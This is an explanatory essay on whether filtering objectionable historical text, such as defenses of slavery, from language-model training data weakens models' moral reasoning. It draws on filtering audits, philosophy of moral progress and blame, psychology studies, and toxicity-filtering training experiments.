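# Does removing objectionable historical text from training data impair models' moral reasoning?

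## What gets removed from training data, and what moral reasoning means here

A large language model learns to produce text from a very large collection of existing text. Before training, developers filter this collection to remove duplicates, garbled pages, personal data, pornography and often text that a word list or an automatic classifier marks as hateful. A good deal of writing from earlier centuries contains or reports racist or sexist statements, so these filters can remove it too. The question is whether a model trained on less of this writing is worse at moral reasoning, particularly about the past.

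Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and longest, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the filtered collection. Reflection AI pretrained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on example answers, then have it generate many answers and reinforce the ones that a grader scores highly. Refusals and most of an assistant's manners come from post-training, while the filters discussed here apply to the pretraining text.

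### Where the old text comes from

Early pretraining collections consisted mostly of web pages and Wikipedia. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers then added books and academic writing to raise the quality. Most copyright-free books are old. Digitized newspapers and published court decisions add more old text, and web crawls pick up transcriptions of all of these. Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts scanned pages into machine-readable text, introduces errors.

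Objectionable historical text expresses or quotes views that people now widely consider wrong. It includes defenses of slavery, treatises on racial hierarchy, eugenics manuals, pamphlets against votes for women, newspaper reports that excuse a lynching, and court opinions that gave prejudice the force of law. Most old text, such as shipping news, records of land disputes, and recipes, would offend nobody.

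In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), for example, the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens. Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that the founders' generation had regarded them as having "no rights which the white man was bound to respect", and he rested the ruling on that view. Justice Benjamin Curtis dissented, pointing out that free Black men could vote in five states when the Constitution was ratified. Frederick Douglass, an abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, repeated Taney's phrase in a speech that May to attack it.

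Text that asserts a view therefore shares most of its vocabulary with text that quotes the view to oppose it, and only the surrounding argument distinguishes them. Sometimes even the argument is not enough, as when Taney presented his sentence as a report of what others had believed while relying on it himself. The published case contains both the opinion and the dissents, so a filter that deletes the whole document removes Curtis's rebuttal along with Taney's opinion.

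### One document, three filters

The simplest filter is a word blocklist, which deletes any sentence, or the whole page, that contains a listed word. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran two lists over samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. With one list, the most common matches were sexual words. The other list came from a database of hate speech, and its five most common matches included "slave" and "blacks". Filtering with that second list removes sentences throughout both *Dred Scott* and Douglass's speech. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) warns that keyword matching and lists of banned websites can exclude a large amount of data by accident.

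A toxicity classifier replaces the list with a trained model that scores each passage between 0 and 1, and the pipeline deletes whatever scores above a threshold the developer chooses. One widely used classifier is Perspective API. Its training data were comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, and its makers define a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020, *RealToxicityPrompts*). Gehman and colleagues counted a passage as toxic if it scored above 0.5. Stranisci and Hardmeier used a threshold of 0.8, which removes less text.

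Taney's prose is courteous and has little of the open abuse that gets a comment deleted, so it could score low on that definition. Douglass called the ruling a "hell-black judgment", so his speech might score higher than the opinion it answers. These are guesses about two texts, but they fit Gehman and colleagues' report that such detectors rely heavily on slurs, swearwords and other surface cues. The detectors also overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority and of text in African American English, and they can make other errors on old spelling and usage.

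How a pipeline combines its scores matters as much as the threshold. When Meta measured toxicity in the training data for *Llama 2* (2023), it scored every line of a document separately and took the average:

score(document) = (score(line 1) + … + score(line n)) / n

Suppose a speech has 200 lines, of which ten quote a vile opinion and score 0.95 each, while the other 190 score 0.02. The average is about 0.07, so a filter that uses the average would keep the speech at any ordinary threshold. A pipeline that filters sentence by sentence would cut the ten quoted lines, removing the opinion that the rest of the speech answers. Other pipelines are designed to err toward removal. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes one that applies two kinds of classifier and keeps the higher score, to let through as little unsafe text as possible.

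The third filter is a quality classifier, which developers build to find useful writing rather than hate. Reflection AI had a strong language model label several hundred thousand web documents as worth keeping or not, then trained a small classifier on those labels. The company used the classifier to sort English web text into twenty tiers and kept the top nine. This stage reduced the text from 14.9 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion.

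A clean transcription of *Dred Scott* would probably pass a quality classifier, since it is formal, orderly prose. A poor scan might be removed before it reaches the classifier, because Reflection AI drops any scanned document whose average OCR confidence falls below 0.8. This step can remove a faded newspaper regardless of the opinions in it. Reflection AI's engineers evidently expected that a classifier might also mistake an unpleasant topic for bad writing, since they tested theirs on well-written documents about taboo subjects.

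These tools differ greatly in how much they remove. In the samples that Stranisci and Hardmeier used, the hate-speech list and all three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of the mentions of known people, while two quality filters removed between 11% and 45% of them. Yet quality filtering removed little of the toxic text. A filter that favored Wikipedia-like writing discarded 15% of sentences but kept more than 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The samples came from the 2024 web, and the results may differ for old text. Still, if a model was trained on little historical writing, its developer's toxicity filter is only one possible cause, and perhaps not the main one.

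### What developers say they remove

Developers disclose little about how they filter training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the filtering into eight strategies, from hand-picked sources to toxicity classifiers. Some developers describe their methods in detail, such as the makers of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, who published both the classifier and the data. But developers increasingly describe their filtering vaguely or not at all, and Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of a strategy for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

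More recent documents from Google are consistent with this. The *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) reports quality filtering and "safety filtering" in line with Google's commitment to responsible AI, but lists no categories of filtered content. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* reports that Google filters irrelevant or harmful content case by case, including content that is pornographic, violent or in breach of laws on child sexual abuse material. Google DeepMind's card for a later model, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card.

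Reflection AI lists pornographic and similar "not safe for work" content, along with personal data, and says filters for individual harms are still to come. Neither company's list of examples mentions racism, sexism or the age of a text. The lists are open-ended, so hateful text may well fall under "harmful content", but outsiders cannot tell. The claim that current developers remove objectionable historical text is therefore an inference from how common filters work, not a stated company policy.

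Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023 without additional filtering of its datasets for toxicity, and gave three reasons. Leaving the text in would make the model more widely usable, for instance for classifying hate speech. It would avoid the "accidental demographic erasure" that over-scrubbing sometimes causes. It would also reduce the number of examples needed for safety tuning, which is part of post-training. The datasets contained little toxic text anyway. In a 10% sample, about 0.2% of the English documents had an average toxicity score of 0.5 or higher.

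On ToxiGen, a test that counts toxic outputs, the largest Llama 2 base model produced them 24.6% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the largest Llama 1 model. Meta speculated that Llama 2 did no better than other models because its training data was only lightly filtered. Meta's first reason for filtering lightly, hate speech classification, is directly relevant here because a model has to recognize harm to classify hate speech. *Llama 2* makes no claim about history or about how moral views change.

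### Three abilities

"Moral reasoning" covers too much to test as one thing, so it helps to divide it.

Harm recognition is the ability to tell that a statement or practice demeans or injures people, even when the wording is polite or indirect. Taney's opinion in Dred Scott is a good test, because a reader who looks only for slurs will miss the harm it does to the people it describes.

Reasoning about moral change means explaining what people once believed about right and wrong, why those beliefs changed, and whether the change was justified. A model that can do this could answer a question about *Dred Scott* by presenting Taney's argument in terms he would have accepted, identifying which of his historical claims Curtis thought were false, and explaining why later generations sided with Douglass.

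The last ability is avoiding anachronistic judgment, which means judging or portraying people in the past as if they had today's knowledge, concepts or norms. A critic who condemns a surgeon of 1840 for ignoring germs makes this mistake, and so does a novelist who gives a Virginia planter of 1800 the opinions of a modern liberal. Condemning *Dred Scott* is not anachronistic, because contemporaries condemned it within months on grounds that were also available to Taney. To tell the difference, a model needs to know what people at the time knew and what they were arguing about.

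A model could do well on one of these and badly on another. Hate-speech tests measure something close to the first but provide almost no evidence about the other two.

### Why the right verdict is not enough

The easiest test, asking a model whether slavery was wrong, would be nearly useless. Modern text condemns slavery so often that a model could answer correctly without having read a single defense of it or a rebuttal of one. Testing only a model's verdicts is therefore a poor way to detect any damage from filtering.

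Much of the research on models' moral abilities has this weakness. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate language models' moral competence. All but one asked for verdicts, and 75% scored the models against a reference answer, such as the majority view of paid annotators. Fewer than half asked models to justify their verdicts, and 39% assessed the quality of the reasoning. None checked whether the justification a model gave had produced its verdict.

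One of the survey's two objections to scoring by verdicts is philosophical. Reasonable people disagree on most complex moral problems, so there is often no single correct answer to match. Snoswell and colleagues propose looking instead for a reasonable agent, one that reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes when it goes wrong. This standard suits historical questions well. Slavery was clearly wrong, but reasonable people often disagree about how much to blame a particular person who lived with it.

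The other objection is to the test cases, nearly all of which are short stories where the morally important facts already stand out. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the last 1%. Such cases don't test moral sensitivity, the ability to notice which facts matter, which a model needs to recognize harm in a long, polite nineteenth-century document.

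Experiments by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) support the worry. *Discerning What Matters* concludes that current evaluations may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the first experiment used standard vignettes, and the models generally beat non-expert humans. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored higher than they did on four of five dimensions. The second experiment hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and left out morally loaded language, and the models' advantage disappeared.

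Morally irrelevant text can also change a model's verdicts. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), adding such text to short scenarios shifted the probability that GPT-4.1 would answer "It's wrong" by an average of 35% when the text was negative in tone and 23% when it was neutral. Both experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent, but general progress doesn't guarantee that. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026), which grades the reasoning process instead of the outcome, found that scores on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks don't predict how well a model reasons about morality.

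### The ideal experiment

To test the question directly, researchers would train two models of the same size and design, using the same procedure. One model's corpus would include objectionable historical text. In the other's, researchers would replace that text with the same amount of unobjectionable writing from the same decades, so that the models would not differ in how much data they saw or in their general knowledge of the period. Both models would then go through identical post-training and take tests of all three abilities, with graders scoring their reasons as well as their verdicts.

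Post-training belongs in the design because it could repair any damage from removing text, hide it or leave it unchanged. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared base and post-trained versions across 14 models, looking for directions inside the networks that correspond to moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. They found that this structure was already present after pretraining and that post-training selectively changed it. A difference between two base models might therefore disappear after post-training, or remain inside the finished assistants without showing up in their moral verdicts.

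No published study appears to have compared the moral reasoning of models trained with and without objectionable historical text. Researchers have varied the amount of toxic web text in training data, audited what filters delete, and trained models on only old writing, and each of these approaches covers part of the question.

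## Arguments from philosophy and from how people learn

No experiment has tested this question directly, so the case for keeping objectionable historical text rests largely on claims about how people learn to reason about moral wrongs. Philosophers have developed many of these claims using the abolition of slavery as an example, because nearly everyone now agrees that abolition was right and both sides left a huge written record.

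### Why exposure might help

A learner needs examples of harm to form a concept of it, and some of those examples have to be politely worded, like Taney's opinion in *Dred Scott*. Training experiments give this idea some support, since models that saw toxic web text in pretraining can be better at detecting toxicity.

Old text doesn't label the harms it describes, though. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell sort moral progress into ten types. One is the development of better moral concepts, and they give sexual harassment as an example. The behavior existed long before the term, but the new concept let victims explain what was wrong with it and organize against it. Reading more memoirs of office life in the 1920s would not have supplied the idea. A model learns the concept from modern text and can apply it to the unlabeled cases in older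 text.

Past errors can also show how decent people come to justify wrongs. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that unaccountable power over others distorts moral reasoning, often without the reasoner noticing. One of her examples is Nicolas de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment thinker who opposed slavery. As Tam recounts in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Condorcet accepted that slavery violated universal human rights but still wanted emancipation to be gradual. He imagined that people freed all at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that the plantation economy would collapse. He also imagined that the masters, despite their rapes and murders, could teach their former slaves to handle freedom responsibly.

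In the Prindle Institute's podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson points out that Condorcet wanted equal rights for women immediately because he thought anything less violated their rights. He didn't apply that reasoning to enslaved Africans, although he agreed that slavery was wrong. The case shows that someone can hold the right principle and avoid applying it by imagining convenient facts. A reader who learns only that slavery was wrong doesn't learn this.

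Reasoning about moral change also depends on exposure because the reasons that moved people were often replies, which make little sense without the claims they answer. Proslavery writers argued at length that enslaved people were happier than the "wage slaves" of the North. Anderson answers that enslaved people kept escaping north, while free workers did not go south in any numbers to be enslaved. The direction of migration is close to decisive as a reply to the claim about happiness, but without that claim it is only a fact about population. The two sides also developed together. *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015) describes how an old consensus that slavery was a tolerable evil broke down, as some Protestants attacked slavery ever more forcefully and others defended it ever more idealistically.

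The history also matters for deciding whether a change was an improvement, because appealing to today's values would assume the answer. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging the process that produced the change. If people changed their norms because they learned something, for instance by correcting a bias or trying a new way of living, there is reason to think the result is progress. Buchanan and Powell also look at causes. In 212 the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to all free men in Roman territory, which made things morally better. But if he only wanted more taxes and soldiers, as some historians suspect, this was not moral progress in their robust sense, which requires people to exercise or improve their moral capacities. On either view, training data that shows only where opinion ended up doesn't give a model enough information to determine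 whether the change was justified.

Moral progress can also be lost. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Buchanan and Powell think that concern for a wide circle of beings is likely to be widespread and stable only in highly favorable conditions. If so, old arguments for exclusion may return in new words, and a model trained on the old versions might recognize them sooner.

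### Why removal might cost little

Most of these lessons come from modern texts. Anderson's interview includes the claim about wage slaves and its rebuttal in one paragraph, without a slur, and Tam also covers Condorcet in one paragraph. If a developer kept every modern work of history and philosophy and dropped every proslavery tract, a model could still learn what slavery's defenders argued and why they were wrong. It might learn this better, since historians add what the defenders left out.

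There is also a reason to think that the tracts do damage. For a passage of n tokens, pretraining adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, where p is the probability that the model gives a token:

loss = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token n | all earlier tokens)]

The formula does not depend on whether the passage is true or decent. Training rewards a model for getting better at continuing a proslavery tract in the tract's own style, and also for getting better at continuing a rebuttal. A student normally comes to such a tract with moral convictions, a teacher and a reason for reading it, while a model in pretraining may have nothing comparable. Models trained only on old text do reproduce some of its attitudes.

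The argument from imitation is weaker than it seems because a language model learns what text is likely to follow a given context. Training pushes a model to continue a proslavery opening with proslavery prose, but the same model could still produce a rebuttal when a schoolchild asks about slavery. A model that has to predict both kinds of text does better if it represents which writers hold which views. Whether a particular model separates these views, and how far post-training helps, are empirical questions.

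The argument from modern histories has weak points too. A modern writer who quotes a proslavery claim usually marks it as false in the next sentence, so the reader doesn't have to find the fault. Snoswell and colleagues criticized tests of moral competence for leaving the model little to work out for itself, and training data can have the same flaw. Historians also choose which arguments to quote, and if they tend to pick the most outrageous ones, a model may learn that defenses of injustice sound outrageous. Finally, the argument assumes that filters would leave modern histories in the training data, even though those histories use and quote much of the same vocabulary as the texts being removed.

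Anderson's work supports exposure to objectionable text less directly than her case studies suggest. In her account, argument alone did little to change slaveholders' minds. Contention did more, by which she means petitions, boycotts, escapes, broken tools and other practical resistance that the powerful found hard to ignore. Anderson (2014) adds in *The Quest for Free Labor* that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the US won more freedom by contesting the terms of their labor than many white abolitionists' abstract arguments would have given them. Those abolitionists could misread what they saw. When freed people refused long hours and grew their own food, white observers attributed it to laziness, although the freed people were feeding their families and avoiding domination by whites.

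If Anderson is right, training on a lot of text by the powerful, who wrote most of the surviving record, could make a model's moral reasoning worse. The text most worth protecting would be testimony from the people who were wronged. A filter that screens for slurs and violence is likely to remove much of that testimony.

Tam disputes Anderson's history. The British campaign against the slave trade began in 1787 and won a ban in 1807, but most of the people who signed its petitions and gave up sugar were white Britons. Anderson's theory requires enslaved people to have taken part equally and directly, and they did neither. Tam also thinks it arguable that people widely understood slavery was wrong long before the campaign. On this view, Britons tolerated the trade because they felt bound by a shared commitment to national honor, and the abolitionists succeeded by persuading them that honor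 now required abolition. A model that had learned only Anderson's account would look for self-serving arguments and could miss people who knew a practice was wrong but went along with it. The campaign's pamphlets would help it choose between the two explanations, although reading both philosophers would already be a good start.

### One argument in four texts

Versions of the claim that enslaved people were content appear throughout the literature on slavery, and what a model could learn from the claim depends on the text that contains it.

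George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, defended slavery in *Cannibals All!* (1857). He called the enslaved people of the South "the happiest, and, in some sense, the freest people in the world" and argued that free laborers were worse off because they had to work or starve. Some of what he wrote about the misery of factory workers was true, which makes the book a hard exercise in recognizing harm. It could teach a model how a defense of slavery works when its author poses as a friend of the poor, but it could also teach the model to write such a defense.

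Theodore Weld, an abolitionist, had published *American Slavery As It Is* eighteen years earlier, with help from his wife, Angelina Grimké Weld, and her sister Sarah Grimké. They went through thousands of Southern newspapers and reprinted what slaveholders had written, including advertisements for runaways that identified people by their scars and brands. In one, a North Carolina slaveholder described a woman whose face he had burned with a hot iron, and added, "I tried to make the letter M." Weld also answered slaveholders' objections, including the claim that they treated their slaves well. A model could learn from this how an offhand remark can be evidence of harm, and how to answer people's defense of a practice with their own words.

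Frederick Douglass's *Narrative* (1845) explains why outsiders often got the wrong impression of slavery. Northerners heard enslaved people singing and took them to be content, but Douglass wrote that they sang most when they were most unhappy. He also described a man who told a stranger on the road that his master treated him badly. The stranger was the master, who sold him to a Georgia trader a few weeks later. Douglass explained that such punishments gave enslaved people good reason to tell anyone who asked that their masters were kind. A slaveholder's account was unlikely to include this explanation, and a modern summary can only report it secondhand.

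In *Moral Capital*, a modern history of the British movement against the slave trade, Christopher Leslie Brown set out to explain why the movement began in the late 1780s and not earlier. His broad answer, given in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, is that the American Revolution and its aftermath created the circumstances for it. Fitzhugh, Weld and Douglass were not trying to answer that question. A model could learn from Brown that moral change may need the right circumstances as well as arguments.

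Whether a word-based filter removed these books would depend little on their arguments. The hate-speech list that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested, which matches "slave" and "blacks", would flag all four. A narrower list of slurs would probably catch Douglass, who quotes his enslavers, and parts of Weld, but miss much of Fitzhugh and most of Brown. Adding "Negro" would catch Fitzhugh, but also his opponents. The antislavery writer Lydia Maria Child used the word in her chapter titles in *An Appeal in Favor of That Class of Americans Called Africans* (1833).

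A filter that worked sentence by sentence could keep the advertisement about the burned woman in Weld's book, which contains neither "slave" nor a slur, while cutting the commentary that explains why Weld printed it. These are predictions from the books' vocabulary, but they suggest that no simple word list can remove the defenses of slavery and keep the replies. A developer who could choose by hand would probably lose least by dropping Fitzhugh, because Weld and Douglass both describe the claim of contentment before they answer it. However, the model would then not be trained on the argument at its strongest.

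### Wrong practices and blameworthy people

How much a particular slaveholder was to blame depends partly on what that person could have understood, but whether slavery was wrong does not. A model that treats these as the same question will make anachronistic judgments.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that it always makes sense to judge past societies morally. He rejected the relativist view that whatever a society approves of is right for that society. His own "relativism of distance" distinguishes real from notional confrontations between outlooks. People are in real confrontation with another outlook if a group of them could adopt it in their actual circumstances without deceiving themselves or losing their hold on reality. Nobody today can live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, so the confrontation with those outlooks is notional. Williams thought that words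 like "good" and "wrong" are out of place in such cases, though he made an exception for justice. He also thought that all cultures existing today were open to judgment.

Miranda Fricker (2010), in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, argues that this test exempts more societies from judgment than Williams intended. It would exempt the Victorians, because a modern group could not sincerely take up their views on women and rank, and it would also exempt some living cultures. More basically, Fricker sees no reason why being unable to adopt an outlook should stop anyone from judging it. *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment* (Gray, 2024) reinterprets what Williams meant by an "outlook" and concludes that Fricker's criticisms can be overcome. The dispute matters little for American slavery, which is recent and which even Williams would have let us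 call unjust.

Fricker's own proposal restricts only blame. She imagines a schoolmaster of a few decades ago who caned boys in the sincere belief that it was right, without sadism or self-deception. What he did was bad, but it is inappropriate to blame him, because caning counted as proper discipline in the routine moral thinking of his day. He is excused only if his ignorance has a historical or cultural cause. A schoolmaster today who can't see the problem when everyone around him can is blameworthy, and so is one from the earlier period who saw that caning was brutal and carried on.

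Fricker also describes a teacher who complacently holds the old view while criticism of it is spreading. She proposes responding to him with "moral-epistemic disappointment", which faults his lack of moral imagination without blaming him. Distance in time does not by itself excuse anyone. Fricker is willing to blame Henry VIII for putting Anne Boleyn to death, since many people at the time could see that killing a wife was wrong.

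Fitzhugh is a harder case for this account than he seems. For Fricker, blame depends on whether the better moral thought was routine in the person's culture, and opposition to slavery was not routine among white Virginians in 1857. She admits that it is often unclear what counts as a person's culture. But her excuse covers people who were unable to form the relevant moral thought, and Fitzhugh plainly understood the abolitionists' view, since he wrote a book against them.

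The case of John Newton, who captained slave ships before he became a priest and wrote "Amazing Grace", raises a different difficulty. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a summary of a lecture by Anderson, says he was deeply religious but had no scruples about the slave trade until abolitionists began to challenge it seriously. If antislavery thinking was out of reach for a man like Newton, Fricker's condition may excuse his trading, but hardly the torture and killing on his voyages. The condition doesn't excuse the trading either if Tam is right that people already understood slavery to be wrong.

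Fricker remarks that deciding whether to blame people in the past takes history as well as philosophy, because the answer depends on how available a moral thought was at the time. A model needs the same historical evidence. Suppose a filter removed the defenses of slavery from a corpus of 1850s writing but left the attacks. Opposition would look routine, and the model might blame people too readily. If the filter also removed the attacks, because they quote so much abuse, the model might infer that hardly anyone objected and excuse people too readily.

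One modern sentence can correct such an impression. Tam, for example, notes that until the 1770s only a tiny fraction of Britain's elites and clergy opposed slavery. But nobody has written such a sentence about most of the people and practices in an old newspaper, which is probably the best reason to keep the original sources, including the objectionable ones.

### Knowing history and noticing racism

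Psychologists have tested a version of the argument for exposure in people. The Marley hypothesis holds that White Americans perceive less racism than Black Americans partly because they know less about past racism.

Nelson, Adams and Salter (2013), in *The Marley hypothesis*, surveyed White students at a midwestern university and Black students at two historically Black universities. They tested how well the students could tell historical fact from fiction, using a method from signal detection theory. The method separates knowledge from mere readiness to believe. Its usual measure is

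d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of real events that a person accepts as real, the false-alarm rate is the share of invented events they accept as real, and z converts each share into standard-deviation units. Someone who accepts 80% of the real events and 30% of the invented ones scores about 1.37, while someone who accepts 80% of both scores zero, even though they are willing to believe in past racism.

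The White students did worse on the history test and perceived less racism, both in isolated incidents and in society at large. According to the University of Kansas' *Researcher correlates awareness of racism to knowledge of U.S. history* (2013), the difference in historical knowledge accounted for part of the difference in how much racism students perceived.

Later results are mixed. In *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism*, Strickhouser, Zell and Harris ran two replications at a different institution in another region. The difference in knowledge between White and Black participants was much smaller than in the earlier work and not statistically significant, and the researchers could not reproduce the finding that this difference explained the gap in perceptions of racism. A 2019 replication with White and Black students at the same racially diverse university did find the knowledge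 gap.

Zell also applied the idea to politics. *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism* (2022) reports two preregistered studies of 463 people in total. White Republicans knew less about historical racism than White Democrats and perceived less racism today. Participants were recruited online through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to PsyPost's *Ignorance of history may partly explain why Republicans perceive less racism* (2022), so this result at least doesn't depend on students.

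All these findings are correlations. Upbringing and personal experience could produce both the knowledge and the perception, and people who already notice racism may read more about its past. In *On the Intentionality of Cultural Products*, Salter and Adams describe a small experiment that came closer to a causal test. Some participants saw a version of Black history that stressed barriers, others saw one that stressed achievements, and a control group saw neither.

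Perceived racism averaged 4.74 in the barriers group, 4.01 in the achievements group and 3.91 in the control group. In a planned comparison, the barriers group scored significantly higher than the other two (p = 0.02), and the difference was large (d = 0.80). But the overall test across the three groups was not significant (p = 0.092), and only about 40 people took part. The achievements group did not differ significantly from the control group. If that holds up, a history that leaves out the unpleasant parts may do little to help people notice racism.

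Even taken at face value, the Marley studies support teaching people about the history of racism, which a modern textbook can do. The researchers measured knowledge of events and did not test the effect of reading racist tracts. They also measured how much racism people perceived, but people who perceive more racism are not always more accurate.

The inference from people to language models is even weaker. A student may do poorly on the history test because nobody taught the events, or because the events reflect badly on the student's own group. A large model has been trained on far more history than any student has read, and it has no obvious group to protect. It would probably pass the test even if its developer had removed every proslavery tract, because modern histories describe the same events. Damage from filtering would more likely appear when the model had to judge an unfamiliar old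 document, a skill the Marley studies did not test in people.

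## Training experiments that vary the amount of toxic text

Several groups have trained nearly identical language models on data containing different amounts of toxic web pages and forum posts. The results bear mostly on harm recognition, because the experiments test whether a model can tell abusive statements from harmless ones. Some of the experiments also follow the models through post-training.

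### Filtering web pages at different thresholds

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The training data came from two public collections, C4, which is a cleaned 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, court opinions and computer code. They scored documents for toxicity with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold. A threshold of 0.95 removed only the most toxic pages, while 0.3 removed 39% of C4. To make a collection more toxic, they also built an inverse filter that removed the least toxic pages.

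Longpre and colleagues trained each model further on labeled examples from each toxicity identification test before giving it that test. They measured toxic generation by giving each model prompts likely to draw out abuse and scoring its continuations with Perspective API. The question-answering tests came from 30 datasets on subjects such as science, news and fiction. The results for C4 below are percentage changes from the model trained on the unfiltered collection.

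| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse filter | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | −0.7 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |

Stricter filters made models less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at recognizing it. The filtered models were trained on less text overall, which may explain their lower question-answering scores. Having less text is a poor explanation for their worse recognition of toxic text, since the inverse filter, which removed the least toxic text, also reduced the training data and recognition improved.

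Most of the loss under the strictest filter came from DynaHate, a test built from examples meant to fool classifiers. The score on its fourth and last round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on ToxiGen fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements about minorities, many of them hateful without using a slur, so it is probably closer to Taney's courteous prose than DynaHate is. The small drop on ToxiGen is little evidence that filtering harms the recognition of polite contempt, although the extra training on ToxiGen's own examples may have made up for what the filter removed.

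Small differences in these results mean little. Longpre and colleagues could not afford to repeat their training runs, but they list two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, from separate comparisons. On the Social Bias Frames test, the two scores are 91.2 and 93.1, a bigger gap than most of the filters produced. Averages over the four identification tests are steadier, at 88.9 and 88.8. The strictest filter lowered the average to 84.3, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance. On the Pile, the same threshold lowered identification by 2.7%, about half as much as on C4.

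Quality filters had a very different effect. Longpre and colleagues used a classifier that favors text resembling Wikipedia and books. Removing 54% of C4 this way raised toxicity identification by 1.8% and toxic generation by 9.6%. This may be partly because toxic text is often well written. In the Pile, books scored highly for quality but contained more profane, toxic and sexual content than any other source. Stranisci and Hardmeier found a similar pattern when they tested quality filters. A developer who filtered only for quality might therefore keep much objectionable text without making the model worse at recognizing harm.

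Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritize a model's ability to identify toxic text when they choose pretraining data, because they can curb toxic output later, so the advice depends on that later step working.

### Why rare concepts may be hard to isolate

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether developers can control a model's toxicity more easily after training the model on more toxic text. They based their argument on how models represent concepts.

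A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, and the further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Steering shifts the activations along a chosen direction while the model runs, for example away from toxicity. But a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. If the toxicity direction overlaps with the direction for medical vocabulary, steering away from toxicity will also disturb what the model writes about medicine.

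Li and colleagues measure this overlap as entanglement. Each feature i has a direction v_i of length 1, and

entanglement(i) = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other features j

The product v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Entanglement is therefore 0 for a feature at right angles to all the others and 1 for a feature that points in exactly the same direction as another or in exactly the opposite direction.

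One feature can become less entangled only if others move closer together. For example, three evenly spaced directions in a plane lie 60 degrees apart, and each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move to within 20 degrees of each other, the third can sit at 80 degrees from both. Its entanglement then drops to 0.17, while that of the other two rises to 0.94.

There is a limit to how well N features can spread out in M dimensions. The most entangled feature must score at least

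√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

For three features in two dimensions, this gives 0.5, which even spacing achieves. Li and colleagues' toy experiment had 12 features in four dimensions, so the floor was √(8/44), or about 0.43.

The toy model was a very small four-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models. Its training data came from three simple random processes. Each process could produce four distinct sequences, and each sequence counted as a feature. Li and colleagues made one process scarce, varied how scarce it was, and trained the model ten times on each mixture. Features from the two common processes had an average entanglement of about 0.8, far above the floor. Features from the scarce process were more entangled, but their entanglement fell toward that average as their share of the data grew.

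Li and colleagues inferred that because a heavily filtered corpus contains little toxic text, a model trained on it might represent toxicity along a direction that overlaps with those of more common concepts. By the same reasoning, a model that had read very few polite defenses of slavery might represent them mainly as formal legal prose and have trouble separating what is wrong with them from their style. This extrapolates from a model with four dimensions, and nobody has tested it.

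### Adding 4chan posts to clean text

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Each version's training data included the same amount of C4 text, which served as the clean data. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation, so that the posts made up from 0% to 25% of the total, in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice with different random starting points.

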